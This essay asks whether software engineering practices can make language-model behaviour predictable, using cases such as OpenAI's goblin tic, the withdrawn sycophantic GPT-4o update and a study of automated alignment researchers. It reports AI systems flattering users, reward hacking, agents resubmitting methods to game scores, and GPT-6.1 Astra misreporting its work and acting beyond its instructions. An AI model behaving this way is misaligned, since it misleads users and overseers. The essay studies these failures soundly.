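# Training AI models as software engineering: can debugging, testing, version control and modular design make model behaviour predictable?

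## How software is made predictable, and how a neural network differs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts to fit example data. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, often with billions of weights. Their developers frequently cannot predict how a change in training will alter what a model does. Software engineers have long faced a milder form of this problem in ordinary programs. To manage it, they write specifications, divide programs into modules, test each change, keep a history of all versions and trace faults to their causes. Some researchers and companies want to apply the same practices to neural networks.

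One explicit advocate of this approach is Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside models. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho writes that developers should be able to understand, edit and debug a model as they do an application, a goal he calls "intentional design". He wants equivalents for models of two everyday programming tools, one that lists the differences between two versions of a program and one that shows where a program failed. This is the company's account of its own aims, and Ho concedes that success is not guaranteed. The interpretability researcher Leonard Bereska is among those who doubt the programme.

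### What each practice contributes in ordinary software

A specification states which output is correct for a given input. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses the example of a program that prepares tax returns. One component computes a person's adjusted gross income, another the deductions, and a third writes the return. Each return is either right or wrong, and a program that got 98% right would count as faulty. When a return is wrong, an engineer can check each component against the inputs it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income component. Repairing that component should never make the whole program less correct, although it may expose another fault that the old one had hidden.

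The tax components are also modules, which means they exchange information only through a fixed interface. The income module takes in a person's data and returns one whole number. If an engineer rewrites everything inside it and the number still meets the specification, the people who maintain the deductions module don't need to read the new code.

Tests check whether this holds in practice. A test runs code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, gives the example of a calculator that must return −3 when it subtracts 5 from 2. O'Reilly's *Unit Testing* defines a unit test as one with a narrow scope, such as a single class or method. Engineers keep their tests and rerun them after every change to catch regressions, which are things that worked before the change and fail after it.

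Bender describes how this affected the server that answers Google's search queries. At one point in its early years, the team had to withdraw more than 80% of releases because they contained faults that affected users. The team's technical lead then required tests with every change to the code. Within a year, the number of emergency releases had fallen by half, while the number of changes reached record levels. This is a before-and-after comparison of one team, reported by its own company, but the size of the drop helps explain why other Google teams copied the policy.

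Version control records every change to every line of a project, so a team can return the whole project to an earlier state. Google's book describes it as a mapping from a file name, a time and a branch (a parallel line of development) to the contents of the file. The history also speeds up debugging, the search for the cause of a fault. The manual of Git, the dominant version control system, describes a command for this search. The developer names an older version that works and a newer one that fails, and Git picks a version about halfway between them for the developer to test. Each result rules out about half of the remaining versions, so 675 remaining versions take roughly ten more steps to search. The search ends at the change that introduced the fault. The method needs a test that clearly passes or fails, and it is most useful when that change is small enough for a person to read.

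Real software falls short of this ideal. Kästner and colleagues point out that most specifications are informal prose, if they are written down at all, and that components which work separately can clash when combined. In their example, one blog plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, the weather plugin no longer finds its marker. Bender adds that fixing one bug often causes another, because engineers have already written code that works around the first. Ordinary software is therefore only partly predictable, and the difference in predictability between it and neural networks is one of degree.

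### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training code calculates an error score, called the loss, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the text is "The capital of France is", the next token is "Paris", and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be about 0.11, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

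The code then computes the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss on the given data would rise as each weight increases. To reduce the loss, the code moves each weight in the opposite direction, by a small fraction (the learning rate) of that weight's component of the gradient. Then it takes the next batch of examples.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the code repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, developers save checkpoints, complete copies of the weights at one moment.

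People write the training code, choose the data and decide what earns a high score, but they do not write the model's behaviour. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the inner workings of models at the AI company Anthropic, said on a podcast from the publisher O'Reilly that models are "almost grown". His team examines them somewhat as a biologist examines a mouse, by switching off a part and seeing what stops working.

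This leaves two kinds of fault that call for different repairs. If a script accidentally cuts the last sentence from every training document, that is an ordinary bug, and an engineer can find the line, correct it and add a test. The team still has to retrain any model that has already been trained on the shortened documents. A model may also pad its answers because the people who scored them preferred long ones. In that case, the training code ran as intended and contains no faulty line. Ho complains that developers in this position get no error message that points to a specific problem, and simply retrain the model on different data.

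### "Changing anything changes everything"

Engineers had already run into this by 2015, when *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, described lessons from maintaining machine-learning systems at Google. In a model that makes predictions from a list of inputs, training sets the weight of each input in light of all the others. If the typical values of one input shift, the best weights for the rest may shift too. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it also to learning settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment.

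If an input has always been slightly wrong, the model has probably fitted its weights to the error, and a colleague who corrects the input without warning makes the predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues suggest training separate models and combining their outputs, but such combinations often work because the models make different mistakes. Improving one model can therefore lower the accuracy of the whole if its remaining mistakes resemble those of the others.

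The argument rests on experience rather than an experiment, and it supports only the claim that the other weights *may* change, which is weaker than the motto. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem more widely, drawing on interviews with 14 engineers at Microsoft and 551 survey replies. It concludes that learned models are harder to keep separate as modules than ordinary software components. An engineer could not yet take a model of English, attach a separate model for ordering pizza and expect the pair to work. Two models in one system could affect each other's training even when separate teams kept the code apart. Engineers also could not adapt a model to a new domain by changing its weights "with a text editor". These findings are self-reports from one company and describe the models of the time.

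Kästner and colleagues recount a case in which correcting one model's output made a photo-captioning system's result worse. The system used one model to detect objects, another to compose 500 candidate sentences and a third to pick the best. For one picture it produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though the picture contained no computer. Researchers then corrected the detector's output by hand, removing the computer and assigning full confidence to every object present. The new caption described a person in glasses holding the bear. Apparently the corrected list gave "glasses" more emphasis, and the sentence model rated glasses as more plausible on a person than on a bear. In the tax program such an outcome would point to a second bug, but the captioning system has no specification for determining which model was wrong.

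### Two behaviours and one shared weight

Those examples involve several models or several inputs, but the same coupling arises inside a single network, as even a toy model shows.

Suppose a customer-service model sets the warmth of its replies with one weight, w. Greetings get warmth w and replies to complaints get 2w. The developers want a warmth of 3 for greetings and 2 for replies to complaints. At present w = 1, so replies to complaints are right and greetings are too cold.

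The developers train on greetings alone:

- The loss is (w − 3)², which is 4 at the start.
- Its slope is 2(w − 3) = −4, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w by 0.4, to 1.4.
- Greetings improve from 1 to 1.4.
- Complaints go from 2 to 2.8, although the training data contained no complaints.

If the developers now take one step on complaints, with the loss (2w − 2)², the slope is 3.2 and w drops to 1.08, which undoes most of the gain on greetings.

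No single value of w meets both targets, but adding a weight does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose the model has a second weight, v, which starts at zero and affects only greetings, so that their warmth becomes w + v. Leaving w at 1 and raising v to 2 would now meet both targets. But a gradient step on greetings raises both weights by 0.4, because both reduce the greeting loss equally well. Complaints still go to 2.8, because the greeting loss does not depend on them. If the developers train on both kinds of message together, the complaint errors pull w back, and repeated steps settle at w = 1 and v = 2. But this protects only the behaviours that the developers included in the data.

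In a large network, the side effect of a small training step on another behaviour is approximately the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's change multiplied by that behaviour's sensitivity to the weight. The sum is zero if the two behaviours share no weights or if the products happen to cancel. In other cases the side effect can still be small, or even helpful. The motto of Sculley and colleagues therefore leaves out what an engineer most needs to know, the size of the side effects in a given model.

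### Terms for what happens inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how a network produces its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding: researchers should be able to use what they know of the mechanism to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They judge that considerable work remains.

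An activation is the value a unit in the network takes when the network processes an input. A feature is a pattern of activations, often a direction (a fixed proportion among many units), that stands for something a person can name. Researchers look for patterns because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, a problem connected with what they call superposition. Ameisen reports that certain units become active both when a model reads "Somebody is tall" and when it reads the French "Quelqu'un est grand", which suggests a feature for tallness rather than for an English word.

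A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property in a model's activations. They might record the activations for a thousand sentences, half of them about tall people, and train the probe to tell the halves apart. If it also succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so this success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

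A researcher using a probe has to choose the property beforehand, which a sparse autoencoder does not require. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For the French sentence, it might return one feature active in texts about height and another active in French texts generally. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts in which each is active.

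Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations or removing it. Ameisen's team asked a model about Michael Jordan and about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Some units promote the answer "I don't know" by default, and a famous name activates other units that suppress them. When the researchers forced the "famous person" units on for a name that was not famous, the model answered the question anyway. Such an intervention does not change the weights, so its effect ends when the researchers stop applying it.

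### Three questions for any change to a model

Three questions test whether a software practice gives developers comparable control over a trained model.

- Could the developers say beforehand what the change would do? An explanation that they find afterwards is useful for repairs, but it is weaker evidence of control. In the toy model they could have predicted both numbers, 1.4 and 2.8, because they knew every weight and what it did.
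- Did the change affect only what they meant it to affect? This property is called locality, and the step on greetings lacked it. Locality is hard to establish for a language model, because nobody has a full list of the things it can do, and a test can reveal a side effect only where someone thought to look.
- Did the change last under further training and use? One step on complaints took back 0.32 of the 0.4 that greetings had gained. A correction may likewise hold on the day of the test and fade in the next round of fine-tuning, or fail when users phrase their requests differently.

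## Tracing a fault to its cause: the goblins in OpenAI's models

In late 2025, ChatGPT users began to notice mentions of goblins in its answers, mostly in metaphors. The habit did little harm. Like the padding of answers to please the people who score them, it was not caused by a faulty line of code. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's search for the cause and is the only source for the internal evidence.

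### From complaints to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The team did not find these increases especially alarming.

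A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4. This time the team looked at which personality each user had chosen for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality had a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's messages) that called for playful language and described the world as strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

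The prompt explained part of the difference. But goblins also seemed to become more common from one model to the next, so the team suspected the training. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

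This is the strongest evidence of the cause, because the comparison holds the task constant and uses the scores themselves. It doesn't show what earned the extra points, though. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The team could have replaced "little goblin" with "small problem", left the rest of the answer alone and scored it again, but OpenAI reports no such test. If the points went to playfulness in general, other verbal tics could develop even if goblins were banned, and the team did later find raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

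### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in replies without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. With invented numbers, for example, the rate might have doubled from 2 to 4 in a hundred answers with the prompt, and from 2 to 4 in ten thousand without it. The company concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other replies. Similarly, in the toy model with one shared weight, training on greetings also changed the replies to complaints.

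According to the account, the tic also spread through the training data. Some of the playful outputs that earned high scores contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Developers then used the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, which made the tic even more likely. When the team searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Most of the mentions of frogs they found were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would have discarded good ones.

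Transfer would produce a parallel rise, but so would a third factor, such as another reward or a batch of data that made creatures more common everywhere. To distinguish these explanations, the developers could train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint on the same tasks, use the Nerdy reward in only one of them, and count the goblins in ordinary replies. OpenAI describes no such experiment and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. The diagnosis is plausible, and several findings support it, but the evidence is correlational.

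### What OpenAI removed, and what stayed in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is weak evidence that the reward caused the habit, because retiring the personality removed the prompt that brought out the most goblins. That would have lowered the count whatever had caused the habit in training.

For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. Doing both at once is a sensible repair, but if the goblins disappear from a later model, it will be unclear which change caused it. The account includes no measurements from a model trained after these changes.

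GPT-5.5 started training before the team found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

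Wired reported on the instruction before OpenAI explained it, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. Futurism's *Creature Feature* collected users' examples, including a bug fix that Codex had called a "goblin with a flashlight", and a member of the Codex team confirmed that the goblins were one reason for the ban. These reports support OpenAI's account of the symptom and the patch, but they don't independently verify the cause.

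The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only while it is in the prompt. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the references to creatures back.

### Could OpenAI have found it earlier?

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a falling test score and point back to a specific change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes one of these easier faults. The developers gave separate points for correct answers and desired behaviours and added them together, and the model learned to collect the behaviour points without getting more answers right. At training step 1302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The book recommends giving the behaviour points only when the answer is correct. This would not have stopped the goblins, because a correct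 answer can still contain a goblin.

Finding the problem early in GPT-5.1 would have taken some luck. Developers can compare how often two models use each word on the same prompts, but many words will differ, and someone has to decide which differences matter. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI knew the word was "goblin" and had measured its rise, so it could have counted the word's uses in trial outputs before the launch. This would have been an ordinary regression test, written after the first bug report. It would have caught the symptom, but finding the cause would still have required comparing the rewards.

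OpenAI could also have compared the rewards before or during training. Goodfire proposes a related check: inspecting preference data before training on it. OpenAI already had reason to watch for changes in its models' manner, because it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It now says the goblin investigation produced new tools for auditing behaviour.

### Tools for locating faults

OpenAI's staff could search their own rewards and training data. The tools researchers have built for other developers mostly address mistakes in the program that trains the network instead. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested four of these tools and the language model GPT-4 on 22 faults, such as a wrong loss function or learning rate. Researchers had planted 13 of the faults in small networks that classify handwritten digits, pictures or news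 stories. The other nine came from programmers' questions on the website Stack Overflow.

Neuralint checks the program against 23 fixed rules without running it. DeepDiagnosis monitors training for known symptoms, and UMLAUT combines the two approaches. DeepFD uses classifiers trained on examples of correct and faulty runs. On average, the four tools identified between 15% and 31% of the faults. GPT-4 identified 84% of them, and 62% of the nine real ones.

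GPT-4 had an advantage in this comparison because it typically offered six or seven suggestions. On average, only 39% of the fault types it named were correct, although the specialised tools did worse on this measure too. One of the researchers had to translate GPT-4's prose into fault types by hand. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors may well do better.

Kim and colleagues then looked for other repairs. They changed one setting at a time, trained each variant ten times and kept those that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. When they counted these as correct answers, the share of faults that DeepFD found rose from 31% to 61%, and GPT-4's share rose from 84% to 91%. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the developer has found the original mistake. Similarly, filtering the data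 might remove the goblins whatever had caused them.

The study did not cover faults planted in the training data, though developers interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) named poor or inconsistently prepared data as one of the most common sources of failure. Their tools for recording and plotting training runs seldom led them to a cause, so they fell back on print statements and their own scripts. One wanted a tool that would suggest a specific change, such as a lower learning rate, when test loss rose. Another complained that tutorials explain how to build a model but never how to debug it.

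One interviewee found that a model was especially poor at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group. The remedy was to find more data with such names and retrain. The interviewees also doubted that one automatic tool could do everything, because its built-in assumptions would fail as the data changed. These findings are preliminary and come from four interviews, all with academic researchers, one of whom had also worked in industry. Zohra and Johnson had 172 usable replies to their sign-up survey, but they used it mainly to find people to interview.

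Data provenance tools, which record where each piece of data came from and what happened to it, address part of this gap. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a bad prediction, estimates which training examples influenced it most, and traces those examples back through every step that prepared them. If a lending model wrongly rejected an applicant, the search might lead to training rows in which a script had replaced missing incomes with zero. The developer could then correct the script and retrain the model.

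PROXAI is a demonstration system for conventional data pipelines. Its influence estimates show which examples probably mattered, but retraining is still needed to confirm them. With a similar record for fine-tuning data, OpenAI could have traced each mention of a goblin to the model that wrote it and the reward that favoured it.

### Repair by trial: Anthropic's automated researchers

Developers can also try to repair a behaviour without finding its cause. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents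 used the scores to choose their next attempts.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, something the model otherwise treats as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
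| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
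| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% |

The last column measures progress from the original score to a perfect one. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. For each failure, the study takes the geometric mean of this progress across three to five tests, so a method gets a total of zero if even one test shows no improvement.

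The agents mostly used known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods fine-tuned the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of preferred and non-preferred answers. The jailbreak methods combined fine-tuning on safe responses with an edit to the refusal-linked direction in the model's activations.

In the best method against deception, an agent tried to fix the fault without changing the model's other behaviour. The small model could name Canberra as Australia's capital, but went along with a text that said it was Sydney. Training it to ignore added text might also have taught it to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent therefore built pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true, and trained the model to correct the false statements and continue from the true ones. It also added examples in which the model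 should obey an instruction about format.

Chen and colleagues checked every method for side effects with three tests, of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. Each test had 200 or 300 questions, so a score had to fall by more than roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the mathematics score fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking.

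Any single drop in instruction-following could be noise, but chance alone would produce ten drops out of ten only about once in a thousand times if the results were independent and rises were as likely as falls. The results were not fully independent, because the runs shared test questions and some of the original models. Even so, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* goes beyond its evidence in claiming that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The paper also states that its check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not certify that they are unchanged.

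For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents also could not reliably predict which methods would work. They explained each method in writing before training, but tried 44 methods for reward hacking and 221 for sycophancy.

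The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from lucky scores. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score, which the team counted as cheating and excluded.

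For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Such a search cannot begin until someone has noticed the failure and found a way to measure it. OpenAI did that for the goblins only after GPT-5.1 was in use.

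## Testing before release: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI had no reason to test for goblins before they appeared, but sycophancy was a known risk. Staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, for some time before an update in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

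OpenAI described the case in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short first account, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the update got through testing. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found the first post thin, likened the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service has failed. As with the goblins, the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI alone.

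### What changed in the reward

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, it tested many small adjustments separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated that model for release. During reinforcement learning, each answer received scores from several sources for such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The model's final behaviour depended on how much each score counted.

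The April update changed how the model used feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). It also added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This score is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

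Changes that look harmless separately can together make training favour flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main reward scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs score gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs score makes up 15% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.645. Now suppose another adjustment makes up a further 15% and scores both answers as the thumbs score does. The frank answer then gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training starts to favour flattery.

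A developer who tested either adjustment alone would have seen the frank answer win. Ten adjustments can be combined in 1,013 ways, so training and testing every combination is impractical. The two blog plugins that Kästner and colleagues describe clashed in a similar way, but an engineer could read their code to find out why.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said each change "may have played a part", and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but perhaps not in general. Neither post reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs score. The explanation is plausible, but it does not show how much each change contributed.

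### What the tests covered

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, testing the model on fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one. These users seemed to like the update.

OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model partly to earn good ratings. A favourable result in this test could therefore show that the training had worked, but not that the ratings were a good guide to what helped users. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss harm that builds up over time, because a user may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of them.

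Staff also tried the model by hand, in sessions they called "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test covered this requirement. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of the release process.

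OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". With hindsight that is clearly true, but the testers had not identified the fault, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they had felt similar unease about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much weight to give a vague warning.

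### The rollback and the new release rules

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which it could do because it still had the old weights. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

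The rollback removed the whole update, including any parts that worked. An engineer who finds one bad change in a program can often reverse that change and keep the others. OpenAI couldn't do the same with the model because training had blended all the changes together.

The company then revised its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release. Previously, only the safety tests did so formally, and most of those concerned harm by malicious users.
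- OpenAI committed itself to blocking releases on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests became part of the release process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little.

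That last expectation shows that the developers could not predict what their change would do, even though they had tested each part of it separately.

### Unit tests for the training code

Tests are more conclusive for the program that trains a model. Kim and colleagues compared tools that look for faults in such programs. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that developers can run like a unit test before training starts. It runs 18 checks on one small batch of data, typically in about a second.

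The tool torchtest2 checks for silent bugs, which make training go worse without stopping the program. For example, a programmer may set up the optimizer, the part of the code that adjusts the weights, and then replace the network's last layer. The optimizer still holds the old layer's weights, so the new layer is never trained. The loss may fall anyway because the other layers adapt. torchtest2 finds the mistake by checking that the optimizer includes every weight it should train and that one training step changes each of them.

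Another check replaces one picture in a batch and confirms that the outputs for the others stay the same. A third measures the loss before training. An untrained classifier with ten categories should give each a probability of about 0.1, so its loss should be close to 2.3. In all these cases, the developer knows the right result without knowing what the model will learn.

Gwardys planted bugs in 191 models of kinds not used in developing the tool. The tool detected 78% of the bugs, compared with 48% for a program that monitors training and 40% for the checks in an older library. It also found a real bug in a published image model, whose prediction for one picture depended on the other pictures in the batch.

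Planted bugs are easier to catch than the ones programmers ask about on Stack Overflow. Of 28 real bugs from that site, only three were of a kind that any check before training could catch. Sycophancy is even harder to catch this way. The code that added the thumbs score could pass all 18 checks because it did what its programmers intended.

### What 3,000 good answers prove

Engineers can also conclude more from a passed test of an ordinary program than from one of a language model. If a calculator correctly subtracts 5 from 2, an engineer can read the line of code that subtracts and see that it treats other numbers the same way. A language model has no line of code for "give frank advice", so its answer to one prompt is weak evidence of how it will answer a rephrased version. It may even answer the same prompt differently next time, because the software usually picks each token at random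 according to the model's probabilities.

Testers therefore have to sample prompts, much as pollsters sample voters. Suppose they draw 3,000 prompts at random from real use and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.001. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because if it were any higher, a sample of this size would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

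If n prompts produce no failures and n is large, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had held just one conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would have meant 500,000 failures a week. To lower the bound on this rate to one in a million, the testers would need three million answers without a failure, and a person or a program would have to grade them all.

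The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose that 2% of conversations concern personal decisions and that the model gives dangerously flattering advice in 5% of those. The overall failure rate is then 0.1%. If the testers use only mathematics and coding prompts, they will find none of these failures, however many prompts they try. If their prompts match the mix of real conversations, about 60 of the 3,000 will concern personal decisions. Even if the model answers all 60 well, the testers can only bound the failure rate in that group at about 5%.

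This resembles what happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI said afterwards that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although many people had come to use ChatGPT for it. A larger sample could not have helped either if the graders were not looking for sycophancy, because the rule of three applies only to failures that somebody recognises.

Tests can also differ from real use in length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods. When employees started using the model, it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and the company paused their access. OpenAI then built new tests from these failures and concluded that tests should match real tasks in kind and length. It reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use.

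### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a perfect test score may not be enough for developers to determine which of several possible models they have. In the toy model with two weights, greetings have a warmth of w + v and replies to complaints have a warmth of 2w. If the target for greetings is 3, a model with w = 1 and v = 2 meets it, and so does a model with w = 2 and v = 1. Both models pass a test that contains only greetings, but the first replies to complaints with a warmth of 2 and the second with a warmth of 4.

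D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting conditions. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary test data but diverged on harder tests, such as degraded photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. Their ordinary test scores were therefore not enough to predict how each copy would behave on the harder tests.

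Underspecification complicates updates because a new version may match or beat the old one on the tests its developers watch but do worse elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute found an example when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model was more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

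### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release stopped after testing

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, because it did not always tell users accurately what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond its instructions, at times continuing without permission or using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

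Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect, showing less "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Training a model to keep going could plausibly make it less willing to stop and ask. If that happened here, it would be another failure of locality, but the reports don't establish the cause.

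The decision shows that a developer can act on bad test results even when a launch is only weeks away. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI will keep the promise it made after the sycophancy case, to block a release on testers' judgement even when the measurements look good, because this time the measurements were bad. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how large a decline stopped the release.

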